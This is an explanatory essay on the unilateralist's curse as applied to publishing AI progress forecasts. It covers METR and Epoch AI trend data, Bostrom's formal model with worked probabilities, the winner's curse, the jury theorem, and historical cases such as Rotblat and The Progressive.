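# The Unilateralist's Curse and the Publication of AI Forecasts

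## Deciding alone whether to publish an AI forecast

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to act too often when any one of its well-meaning members can act alone, because the member with the most favourable estimate of the action decides for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the problem and gave it its standard analysis in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. People who forecast AI progress face it when several of them have the same sensitive finding and each decides, without asking the others, whether the world would be better off knowing.

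### Timelines and trend analyses

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The level matters as much as the date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, chose the "superhuman AI researcher", which is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the best human team in the world without any AI. In November 2026, all of them thought this point would probably arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. That August, the group member who expected the fastest progress had given only even odds of its arriving before 2029.

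A trend analysis measures how some driver or result of AI progress changes over time, and forecasters often extend the trend into the future. One widely used example comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation first estimates how long a skilled professional needs for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and pays people to try most of them. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled professional two hours, however long the model itself spends on them.

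Repeating this for successive models reveals a trend. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update that used 228 tasks, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. It doubled every 131 days among models from 2023 onwards, and every 89 days among those from 2024 onwards. METR acknowledged that some of that speed comes from the new choice of tasks, but doubling times had also shrunk on the older task set, to 165 and 109 days over the same two periods.

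A timeline extrapolated from a trend can go wrong quickly. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, described an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. At the start of 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. The long-run doubling rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra predicted 24 to allow for a faster recent pace. A month later, a model already had an estimated horizon of around 12 hours.

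### Many people, the same data

Research institutes, evaluators and independent writers with only a newsletter or forum account all produce AI forecasts. They can reach the same finding because much of the data is free to everyone. METR posts its analysis code and raw data. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lets anyone reuse its data with credit and also uses data from others. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. One measure was METR's time horizon, and another drew partly on mathematics scores from MathArena, an outside source. Three of the four showed strong evidence that progress had sped up. Those three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress may not have sped up as much in other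 areas.

Several people had found much the same thing at other times and with other methods. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, used METR's numbers in August 2025 to estimate that progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an index that combines many tests rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward. A forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, identified the acceleration in METR's January 2026 update and then gave a median timeline of three years to artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual work. These analyses share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent measurements would be. But none of them required a colleague's permission or confidential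 data.

Other findings depend on private access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the AI company Anthropic let METR examine internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up its own research. Anthropic kept the right to redact and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions. On 5 November, the day of release, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) told a general audience the headline result, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

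New forecasts followed within days. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued on 6 November that a naive extrapolation led to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Lifland and colleagues published four days later and named METR's report as the largest single influence on their new dates. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, a post for the research group Forethought, also moved strongly towards shorter timelines. By 18 November there were enough revisions for the independent writer Zvi Mowshowitz to survey them at length in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). Whoever releases a finding like this also supplies premises for other people's forecasts, and cannot control what they conclude.

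### What a published forecast can do

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) classifies the ways that publishing true information can cause harm. He defines an information hazard as a risk of harm from the spread, or possible spread, of true information. A mistaken forecast can also do harm, but the term does not cover that harm.

Two entries in the typology bear directly on forecasts. A competitiveness hazard arises when a rival learns something that strengthens its position, which is the worry behind Anthropic's redactions. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea or piece of data that is already "known". Attention hazards matter a great deal for trend analyses, which can be unsafe to release even when the data are already public. A table of test scores can sit on a website for months before anybody notices that the scores have started rising faster, and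 a clear chart with a striking title reaches people who would never have opened the table.

In the case of a finding that AI progress has sped up, the possible harms are easy to list. Investors may put more money into AI development. A company or a government may conclude that it is falling behind and join a race in which safety testing looks like lost time. Developers may also learn which methods pay: Epoch AI linked the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and a laboratory that had neglected them could take the hint. (By 2026 it is hard to imagine a serious laboratory that still needed it.)

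The possible benefits come through the same channels. Governments get warning that they have less time to prepare than they thought. Safety researchers can choose problems that will matter soon and drop projects that would finish too late. Outsiders can check the work, which they cannot do with a private memo. A single document often has both good and bad effects. Lifland and colleagues used their forecast to argue for an urgent pause in the development of the most advanced AI, but an executive at a rival company could read it as a reason to hurry.

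Bostrom did not try to weigh the harms of information against its benefits, though he allowed that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, because the benefits are so much larger. A forecaster who accepts his whole typology still has to estimate the balance for a particular finding, and that estimate may be wrong.

### One is enough

Other people may also be able to publish the forecast. Bostrom and colleagues define a unilateralist situation as one in which each member of a group can bring about an outcome, or block it, whatever the others think. Publication fits the first half of this definition almost perfectly, because one team with a web page can publish a forecast and the others cannot undo that by staying silent.

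Bostrom and colleagues' clearest example of such a situation ending badly is the introduction of rabbits to Australia, which did not involve information. In the mid-nineteenth century Australia had almost no wild rabbits, though many people were in a position to introduce them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy livestock farmer, had a dozen or two shipped from England. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm and might provide a touch of home", as well as some hunting. The rabbits multiplied, destroyed large areas of farmland and became the country's most reviled pest. Once Austin had acted, it no longer mattered that other landowners had imported none. The story is better evidence for that point than for the rest of the theory, because Bostrom and colleagues do not show that the others had considered importing rabbits and decided against it.

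When each member of a group honestly estimates whether an action would do more good than harm, some guess too high and some too low. If the action is harmful, most members may well see that, but the larger the group, the more likely it is that someone overestimates the benefit enough to act. Members who guessed too low cannot offset this mistake, because they can only refrain, and they were already doing that. Groups therefore act too often, even when nobody is selfish, reckless or biased. The next section gives the mathematics.

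When an action really is beneficial, one or two overcautious members do no damage, since somebody else will probably take it.

### Five teams with one finding

Suppose five research teams, working separately, find from public data that AI progress has sped up. The finding is true, and each team can publish it. All five care only about the common good, and they differ only in their estimates of what publication would do. Four teams think the extra investment and the pressure to race would outweigh the benefit of warning governments, so they would keep quiet. The fifth thinks the warning is worth more, so it publishes.

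The world now has the finding, just as it would if all five teams had voted to release it. If only one of the five, picked at random, had found the speed-up, the chance of publication would have been one in five. Because all five found it, publication was certain, even though each team's view is the same in both cases. If the other four were right to withhold the finding, they cannot undo its release, because nobody can make readers forget a chart. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is most serious when an action is irreversible.

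The example leaves open whether the four teams were right. Publication may do good on balance, in which case the four misjudged it and everyone benefited from the fifth team's decision. A team is not wrong merely because it is the only one to publish. The curse is that, over many such cases, the harmful findings that some team overrates come out along with the beneficial ones.

The fifth team is the most optimistic of the five about the value of publishing, which has no fixed connection with how fast a team expects AI to improve. A team that expects superintelligence within a year might say nothing, for fear of intensifying a race. But Lifland and colleagues expect something close to that and published at once to raise the alarm.

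A forecaster who expects slow AI progress can still be the most optimistic in the group about the value of publishing, and so be the one who publishes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the independent writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that well-known charts of AI progress greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He compared projections based on METR's time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about AI's performance on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Publishing this argument might calm a race, or it might persuade governments to put off preparations they need. Naam evidently judged it worth releasing.

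There are three main views on what the fifth team should have done. The first is that it should have held back unless the expected benefit of publishing looked well above the expected harm. The second favours open publication, because forecasts mostly do good and secrecy also does harm. The third is that the decision should never have belonged to one team, and the five should have settled it together by consulting, voting or deferring to somebody else's judgment. The disagreement depends partly on whether real forecasters resemble the five teams. Forecasters who read the same data may not make independent errors, they may want different things, and a finding that anyone can compute may have come out within months regardless. The disagreement also depends on whether forecasters are already so cautious that too little gets published, and on whether asking others before publication has changed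 what organisations release.

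## The formal argument that separate decisions publish too much

In the five-team example, one team's favourable estimate decided the outcome for all five. Bostrom and colleagues built a small model to show how often that goes wrong. The model uses only basic probability and works for any number of teams.

### From one team's error to the group's

Let V* stand for the true net value to the world of publishing the finding. V* is negative if publication does more harm than good. Nobody knows V*, but N teams hold the finding and each forms an estimate of it. A team's estimate equals V* plus an error, d, which may be positive or negative. The errors are independent, so one team's error gives no clue to another's. They all follow the same probability distribution, described by a function F: for any number x, F(x) is the chance that an error comes out at x or below. (Statisticians call F the cumulative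 distribution function.)

Each team then follows the naive rule of publishing if and only if its own estimate is above zero. This would be sensible if only one team had the finding.

Now suppose publication would be harmful, so that V* is below zero. A team publishes anyway if its error is big enough to lift its estimate above zero, which means that d has to exceed −V*. If V* is −1, for instance, the error has to be more than +1. The chance that the error falls short of this is F(−V*), so the chance p that any given team wrongly publishes is

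p = 1 − F(−V*)

The finding stays private only if every team avoids the mistake. One team avoids it with probability 1 − p. Because the errors are independent, all N teams avoid it with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance P that at least one team publishes the harmful finding is whatever is left over:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V*)^N

### The five-team example in numbers

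Calculating percentages from these formulas requires assuming a distribution for the errors. Bostrom and colleagues chose a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of errors lie between −1 and +1. The standard deviation also sets the unit of value, so the harm from a finding with V* = −1 is about as large as a typical team's error in judging its value.

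For such a finding, each team has only a 15.9% chance of making an error above 1 and wrongly publishing. But all five teams correctly withhold it 42.2% of the time, so at least one team publishes the harmful finding 57.8% of the time.

If the finding is beneficial, with V* = +1, a team wrongly withholds it when the team's error is below −1, which again has a 15.9% chance. The finding stays private only if all five teams make this mistake, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10,000.

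| Number of teams | Chance that a harmful finding (V* = −1) comes out | Chance that a beneficial finding (V* = +1) stays private |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 82% | about 1 in 100 million |
| 20 | 97% | practically zero |

The chance of a wrong decision is just under 50% with four agents and passes 50% with five. Bostrom and colleagues wrote that it passes 50% at four, but this slip doesn't affect their argument.

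A single team is as likely to publish a harmful finding as to withhold a beneficial one. Each added team makes it more likely that a harmful finding is published and less likely that a beneficial one stays private. Suppose that half of all findings are worth +1 and half −1. Somebody who always knew V* would publish only the good half, for an average gain of 0.5 per finding. One naive team averages 0.34. Two naive teams also average 0.34, because the additional good findings the second team publishes exactly offset the additional bad ones. With more teams the average falls, to 0.21 with five and 0.02 with twenty. Twenty naive teams publish practically everything, so the world gets almost no benefit from their judgment.

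The size of the harm matters too. At least one of five teams will publish a finding with V* = −0.5 84% of the time, but a finding with V* = −2 only 11% of the time. Mildly harmful findings usually get published but do little damage, while very harmful ones rarely get published because few teams misjudge them badly enough. The expected loss, which is the harm multiplied by the probability of publication, is greatest when V* is close to −1. The worked example is therefore close to the worst case for five naive teams with errors of this size.

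As the number of teams grows, P approaches 1. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas proved this in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier draft of the paper, and noted one exception. If errors have a maximum size and the harm is greater than that maximum, no team publishes. For example, if no team could overrate a finding by more than 3, a finding with V* = −4 would stay private however many teams held it. Normal errors have no maximum, but very large ones are so rare that P can rise slowly. With V* = −3, more than 500 teams would be needed to make publication more likely than not.

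### Why well-meaning, unbiased teams are enough

The derivation holds even if the teams are unselfish and unbiased. Whether the finding is published depends only on the highest estimate, and the highest of several noisy, unbiased estimates is usually too high. With standard normal errors, the highest of five estimates exceeds the true value by 1.16 on average, and the highest of twenty by 1.87. So when V* is −1, the most optimistic of the five teams will, on average, estimate the value of publishing at slightly above zero.

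Selfishness and bias can make excessive publication worse, but they are separate problems. A team that wanted credit for a discovery might publish a finding it correctly judged harmful to everyone else. A team that generally overrated publication might release harmful findings even if no other team had them.

A bias against publishing does not remove the curse either. Suppose every team underrates the value of publishing by one unit, on top of its random error. Five such teams would still release a finding with V* = −1 about 11% of the time, and twenty would do so 37% of the time. The 2013 draft acknowledged intermediate cases in which the curse usefully offsets a group's excessive pessimism. It said these cases may be rare but offered no evidence.

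### The winner's curse

The same pattern, known as the winner's curse, turned up in auctions long before anybody applied it to publication. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) credits the first description, in 1971, to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. When several companies bid for the right to drill on the same land, the oil is worth the same to all of them, but nobody knows how much there is, so each company relies on its own experts' estimate. Even if those estimates are right on average, the company with the highest one will tend to win, and its estimate is probably too high. It then pays more than the rights are worth, or at least makes less money than it expected.

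An excerpt in Fortune (2025) from a book on the subject explains what the engineers had noticed. Their company won the auctions in which its geologists had been especially optimistic, so its wins were not a random sample of the auctions it entered. Published forecasts are likewise not a random sample of the findings that forecasters hold, because each was released by somebody who thought it worth publishing.

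Thaler describes an experiment in which Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students in Boston. Each jar was worth $8. The students' average guess was only $5.13, yet over 48 auctions the average winning bid was $10.01, and the typical winner lost about $2. A single optimistic bidder was enough to produce a loss, even though most students had guessed too low.

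The number of bidders also matters. In experiments by Kagel and Levin, groups of three to five bidders generally made a profit, though only about 65% of what fully rational bidders would have made. Groups of six or seven lost 88 cents per auction, where rational bidders would have gained $4.68. The students bid more aggressively in the larger groups, when they should have been more careful. This applies only partly to forecasting. A bidder who faces more rivals has some reason to bid higher, to avoid losing the auction. In the model of publication, there is nobody to outbid, and P rises with the number of teams even though no team changes its behaviour.

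Bostrom and colleagues distinguish the winner's curse from the unilateralist's curse by people's goals. A bidder wants a purchase that is good for the bidder, while a team in the model wants a publication that is good for everyone. The curses also differ in who is harmed by a mistake. An oil company that overpays loses its own money, and it finds out when the wells turn out to be dry. When a team publishes a harmful forecast, the whole world shares the damage, and the team may never learn of it.

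In auction theory, rational bidders respond by bidding less than their best estimate, and lower still when the value is more uncertain. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020), written to explain that year's economics prize, credits Robert Wilson with this result. The threshold rule applies the same idea to forecasts by having a team publish only if its estimate exceeds a positive threshold that rises with the number of others who could publish.

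### The contrast with Condorcet's jury theorem

The claim that adding competent people makes a group's decisions worse appears to contradict a famous result. In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet considered a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives his theorem in modern form. Suppose every voter has the same chance of being right, this chance is above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Then the chance that the majority is right increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

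The five teams meet all of these conditions. Each one judges correctly whether publication is harmful 84% of the time, and their errors are independent. If they voted on a finding with V* = −1, the majority would choose wrongly 3.1% of the time. With nine teams, this would fall to 0.7%. Under the naive rule, the chance that at least one team releases the same finding is 58% with five teams and 79% with nine.

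The teams have the same information under a majority vote as under the naive rule. A majority vote follows the middle estimate, which gets closer to the truth as the group grows, while the naive rule follows the highest estimate, which gets further from it. A team that thinks publication is harmful can cancel a vote in favour by voting against, but under the naive rule its silence doesn't stop another team from publishing.

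Bostrom and colleagues present the jury theorem as a result about the group's average estimate, but strictly speaking it concerns majority votes. They describe something closer to the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent, unbiased estimates settles near the true value. Their contrast holds either way. When V* is −1, the average of the five teams' estimates would be above zero only 1.3% of the time.

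### If publication could be undone

The curse is milder when people can reverse an action, but Bostrom and colleagues argue that it does not disappear. Undoing a mistake takes resources, and the harm may happen before anybody notices it. People who disagree may also use a lot of resources repeatedly doing and undoing the same thing.

In the model, being able to withdraw a finding reduces the harm from a wrong publication. The chance of a wrong publication stays the same if teams follow the same rule, because they still make the same errors. If withdrawing a finding removed half of its harm, the expected loss for five teams at V* = −1 would drop from 0.58 to 0.29. The gain might be smaller in practice, because teams might publish more freely if they knew they could withdraw a finding.

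Correcting a wrong forecast will change some readers' minds, but a true finding contains no error to correct. Lewis, Millett and colleagues warned in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) that it can backfire to try, too late, to suppress biological research that could help someone make a weapon. A public argument over whether the research should have come out draws attention to it, and may show people with bad intentions which methods experts consider most dangerous. A trend in AI progress is far easier to remember and repeat than a laboratory method, so withdrawing it would probably achieve even less.

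### What the argument proves

It follows from the formulas that as more teams follow the naive rule, the chance that at least one team publishes a harmful finding rises and the chance that they all withhold a beneficial one falls. Compared with somebody who knew V*, and so would publish every beneficial finding and no harmful ones, several naive teams publish too much in almost any realistic mix of findings. With five teams and findings worth either +1 or −1, they would publish too little overall only if the beneficial findings outnumbered the harmful ones by more than 5,700 to one.

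The argument does not prove that any particular forecast is harmful. The formulas take V* as an input, so they can't show whether it is positive or negative for a real finding. Bostrom and colleagues' example of the hydrogen bomb shows how hard this can be to judge. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it. They argued that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, and that ending the secrecy was worth the help their article might give to countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa. As in the five-team example, four holders of the secret had kept quiet and a fifth published it. Bostrom and colleagues nevertheless thought it was perhaps too soon to say whether the magazine had been wrong.

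A team can still be right to publish. With the same even mix of findings worth +1 and −1, five naive teams publish nearly all of the good ones and 58% of the bad ones, so about 63% of the findings they publish are beneficial. A team has much more reason to worry if it learns that the other four all judged publication harmful. If it knows nothing else about their estimates, the odds are about 150 to 1 that they are right, assuming all five teams are equally reliable and make independent errors.

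The proof also does not show how teams would behave if they understood the problem. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts the formal result but argues that fully rational teams would not follow the naive rule. A team's choice makes a difference only if all the others stay silent. If the others are following the naive rule, their silence means that they all think publication harmful, which gives a rational team a reason to stay silent too. But if every team reasons this way, they will all stay silent whatever they think, and their silence is no longer evidence of their views. A team that thinks publication beneficial then has a reason to trust its own estimate and publish.

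The post escapes this circle by having teams that favour publication publish only some of the time, with a lower probability in larger groups. In its model, where each team sees only a "good" or "bad" signal, the chance of wrongly publishing then levels off as the group grows instead of approaching certainty. It can still level off at a high figure, and beneficial findings sometimes stay private. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved a related result for identical agents who cannot communicate. If they all follow the best shared strategy, none of them can improve the outcome by switching alone. The curse in its full strength therefore depends on the assumption that people follow the naive rule.

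The model's other assumptions are just as important. The full list is:

- The teams agree on what would make an outcome good, so there is one V* for all of them.
- V* does not depend on which team publishes, or on how many do.
- All N teams hold the finding and any of them can publish it alone. If none of them does, it stays private.
- The teams' errors are independent.
- The errors follow the same distribution, and mistakes large enough to make a harmful finding look beneficial are possible. The percentages given here also require normal errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.
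- Each team follows the naive rule. It does not consult the others, and it makes no allowance for the fact that they could publish too.
- Publication is final, so the world receives the whole of V*, good or bad.

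## The case for holding back sensitive forecasts

The formulas do not show how often real groups behave like the five teams. Armstrong (2016) took up that question in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, soon after Bostrom and colleagues' paper appeared. He wrote that their argument "has the advantage of being true", but he thought that society usually keeps the curse under control. Because he believed that most people could safely ignore the curse most of the time, the exceptions he listed are a good starting point for the case for restraint.

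### Where nobody catches the mistake

Spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, and Armstrong reckoned that most cities could afford it. If every city decided alone, one would almost certainly start. But a single city seems very unlikely to go ahead over the world's objections, because countries settle such matters through long, tedious negotiations. In these talks they also share information and compare estimates, which reduces the curse, though nobody designed the talks to do so.

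In other cases, later checks reduce the need to hold back. Suppose a researcher searching by computer for malaria drugs finds a promising molecule that may have side effects. Many competitors are running similar searches, so this looks like a unilateralist situation. Armstrong thought the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on anyway, because drug development has many later stages devoted to finding side effects.

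Much of the case for restraint depends on whether a forecast resembles that molecule. Other researchers will check a forecast's accuracy, but confirming a true forecast only makes it more persuasive. Nobody is responsible for testing whether a true forecast will do more harm than good. Developers, and sometimes governments, will later test the AI systems that the forecast might help bring forward, so the case also depends on how far anyone should rely on those tests.

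Armstrong named three conditions under which people should not rely on society's usual safeguards. One is a tail risk, a small chance of an extremely bad outcome. His example was research that altered flu viruses in ways that could make them more dangerous. The viruses might escape from a laboratory, or terrorists might use the published methods. When critics objected, the researchers pointed to internal reviews, reviews by colleagues with similar priorities, and the general value of knowledge. Scientists had developed these safeguards for ordinary research, and Armstrong saw no reason to think they could cope with rare disasters. Such disasters also leave little data, so people have to rely on theory and their estimates differ widely, which makes the curse worse.

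The formulas support him on this last point. If the standard deviation of the five teams' errors doubles from 1 to 2, the chance that at least one team publishes a finding with V* = −1 rises from 58% to 84%. For a far more harmful finding, with V* = −3, it rises from 0.7% to 29%. Teams therefore need to estimate harm fairly accurately to reliably avoid publishing very harmful findings, and forecasters have almost no record of how charts affect races between AI companies.

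Weak regulation is another of the conditions. When leaded petrol came onto the market in the 1920s, governments had no efficient way to catch pollution. Armstrong argued that its designer should therefore have taken much more care, since nobody else was going to catch a mistake. Forecasters are in a similar position, because they generally need no outside approval before they publish. (Few people would want a government office that approved forecasts in advance, so this is unlikely to change.)

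The remaining condition is that the technology is new. Governments seldom regulate new technologies before they arrive, and rarely do it well when they try. Armstrong thought this mattered less if somebody could quickly fix or ban a harmful product afterwards, so he worried less about small companies than about companies like Google and Microsoft, which can reach so many people at once that banning a product becomes unrealistic. Small forecasters don't get the same exemption, because a lone newsletter writer is no more able to recall a published finding than a large institute is.

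Armstrong concluded that future AI would meet all three conditions, though he explicitly excluded the AI of 2016. Today's AI looks much like the future AI he had in mind. In September 2026, the forum post *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quoted a warning from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and that this could outrun people's ability to control it. The post argued that readers should ignore such warnings because the companies that issue them keep releasing stronger models. Neither Amodei nor the post describes a field that can reliably slow itself down, whether or not the companies are sincere.

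Armstrong, however, was writing about technologies rather than forecasts. His argument applies to forecasts of AI progress only if they make dangerous development noticeably faster.

### The criticism of Epoch AI

Some readers of Epoch AI's work have worried that it does that. When the institute announced its launch in 2022, a commenter asked how it decided what to analyse and how to present the results. The commenter thought publishing analyses of future AI could be extremely beneficial, but could also get people excited about scaling up AI models, which means training larger ones with more data and computing power. The announcement had linked to an article in *The Economist* that showed Epoch AI's work under the title "The blessings of scale".

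The commenter did not claim that this article had done more harm than good, but its title is a fair illustration of the worry. Epoch AI supplied research on trends, and *The Economist* added the word "blessings". A forecaster can write soberly and still have no say over the headline. Epoch AI replied that any staff member could object to a planned publication, and that large companies already had such strong incentives to invest that talk of scaling was unlikely to add much.

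A later forum post made a broader complaint, arguing that Epoch AI was telling investors and policymakers how much money was at stake in AI and which bottlenecks they needed to get around, and was building benchmarks, or standard tests, that developers could use as targets. The author reasoned that this work raises the risk of catastrophe if nobody yet knows how to make very advanced AI safe. The author also objected to a podcast in which Epoch AI's staff discussed AI replacing human workers within five to ten years, apparently without hinting at the dangers.

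Epoch AI's director accepted part of the charge. Speaking personally, the director said the organisation was willing to publish some work that might speed up AI development, because reliable evidence about AI would improve decisions elsewhere. The examples were a benchmark of mathematics problems and a paper on distributed training, which spreads the training of one model across separate sites. Both are more useful to an engineer than a chart of past progress, which mostly gives developers a reason to hurry. Developers can train a model to do better on a benchmark, for example.

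Neither critic identified an investment or a model that would not have existed without Epoch AI. Another forum discussion offered a more specific example. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, an accompanying document described tests of the model by the group that later became METR. One participant suggested that this description may have inspired AutoGPT, a program that had GPT-4 work through a task by repeatedly prompting itself. The same participant noted that many people were already building similar things, and guessed that the tests had brought such programs forward by no more than a few weeks. This is one person's guess about one case, but it suggests that even a sympathetic observer thought the effect was small.

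### Have the companies already thought of it?

An argument related to Epoch AI's reply about incentives is that AI companies already know so much that outsiders have nothing to teach them. Cameron D. (2026) rejects this argument in *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe*, while admitting to having relied on it in the past. The argument starts from the claim that understanding AI's abilities has many strategic benefits, particularly for timelines. The next step is that people who build AI may read what safety-minded outsiders write, but have thought about the same questions for longer and more thoroughly, so the outsiders' writing will contain nothing new to them and cannot speed up AI.

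Cameron D. objects that some questions have a "high surface area", meaning that they have many interlocking parts, many possible links to other subjects, and many approaches that look promising, even if only some of them will work. Cameron D.'s examples are how to align AI with human aims, how the brain works, and almost any problem in economics, sociology or political science. Economists had been studying choice for generations when two psychologists, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, opened up a new way of thinking about it with prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains against losses.

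If the question of how to build more capable AI is like this, a company with hundreds of brilliant researchers can still leave many approaches untried. Those researchers may have thought about the question more deeply than any outsider and still have missed some ideas.

Other forum writers have given reasons to expect gaps. A large organisation can pursue only so many ideas at full strength, and it develops its own fashions about which ones are promising. An outsider can therefore have an effect without a new idea. A researcher may already know of a dozen possible obstacles to progress, and a well-argued post about one of them may lead the researcher to give it higher priority. This is Bostrom's attention hazard on a small scale. Obscure posts are also less safe than they used to be, because a developer can now use an AI system to search whole forums for neglected ideas.

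One of these writers also pointed out a problem with the excuse that nobody important will read or believe a post. An author who really expects that has no reason to publish, since the post wouldn't do any good either. The post matters only if it is right and people act on it, so the author should judge it on that assumption. This is a good point but not a decisive one, because a finding can be new to a government minister and already familiar to an AI company, and publishing it may then do good without much harm.

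Arguably, such posts also rarely help developers. Researchers tend to be strongly attached to their own approach and are hard to dissuade even when someone is trying. Often everyone in a field knows the obstacle but nobody knows how to remove it, so pointing it out again achieves little.

The weight of Cameron D.'s objection depends on what a forecast contains. The rate at which test scores are rising reveals little to developers, because anyone with the data can calculate it and an AI company has better data on its own models than any outsider. An explanation of why the scores are rising, or of what is holding them back, could reveal more. To argue convincingly that human-level AI is far away, a forecaster needs to say what present systems lack, and a developer can treat the answer as a list of things to fix. A detailed case for slow progress could therefore help developers more than a bare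 chart of rapid progress would.

Cameron D. does not propose a rule based on the objection, and admits to not knowing what to do about the essay's conclusion, writing that "Maybe the answer is nothing". The essay's stated aim is to prompt more discussion, reflection and caution.

### Rotblat's silence

Bostrom and colleagues describe the historical case closest to a forecaster's position. In 1939 the Polish nuclear physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that when uranium atoms split, they release more neutrons than it takes to split them. He realised that this could produce a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments and could release similar information. He believed the discovery was a threat to mankind, so he vowed to tell nobody.

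Then the war broke out. Rotblat thought Germany was probably working on an atomic bomb, and decided that disclosure was now in the public interest. He confided in colleagues, which according to Bostrom et al. set off Britain's bomb project. He later joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb. By the time he left, he believed he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the likelihood that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

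Rotblat was right about the physics, but he came to think he had misjudged how governments would behave once they had the information. A forecaster has to make the same kind of judgment when deciding whether a chart will calm a race or intensify it. Fear of a rival also changed Rotblat's mind, and a forecaster today might similarly publish to warn one country that another is catching up.

In the formal model each team decides only once, whereas Rotblat had to keep deciding, and silence that seemed right in peacetime seemed wrong a few months later. If all five teams reconsidered once, with new, independent errors, a finding with V* = −1 would have an 82% chance of being published, the same as if ten teams held it. In practice, a team's second judgment would resemble its first, so the increase would be smaller.

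The parallel is imperfect. Publishing a forecast is riskier in one respect, because Rotblat spoke privately to people he trusted, whereas a forecast on a website reaches everyone, including the rival. It is less risky in another, because a chain reaction is the physical basis of a bomb, while nobody can learn how to build anything from a trend line. Rotblat also wanted to help his own side build the weapon first, whereas Lifland and colleagues published their timelines to argue for a pause.

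Rotblat's silence and his later decision to break it may both have made very little difference. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its own measurements of the extra neutrons in *Nature* in the spring of 1939, so the central fact was public before the war began. The British project owed at least as much to a memorandum that the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote in 1940 as to Rotblat. Bostrom and colleagues call the case only a "possible example" and, as with *The Progressive*, leave open whether he acted wrongly.

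### What restraint asks of a forecaster

Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity, under which people in a unilateralist situation should become less likely to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. A forecaster can follow it without contacting anyone by using the threshold rule. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold when the true values of findings and the teams' errors both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Two teams should each publish only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four teams only if it exceeds 1. The same calculation gives about 1.1 for five teams.

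If all five teams use that threshold, the chance that a finding with V* = −1 is published falls from 58% to about 8%. However, a finding with V* = +1 then stays private about 5% of the time, which would almost never happen under the naive rule. The improvement also depends on every team taking part. If one team adopts the threshold and the other four keep using the naive rule, that team gives up some influence, but the harmful finding is still published 51% of the time.

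Forecasters can hold back sensitive details without staying silent. If the explanation is more useful to developers than the number, a forecaster can publish the number without the explanation, choose a dull title, or show the full analysis only to the officials who need it. One forum post goes much further and urges AI researchers to keep their ideas to themselves, including many about safety. It argues that making AI safe takes longer than making it powerful, so safety work loses more from every acceleration. Its author accepts that this secrecy would make safety research harder. Armstrong, whose position is far milder, said that a company worried about the curse might still be right to release its product, provided it did not rely on its own naïve first judgment.

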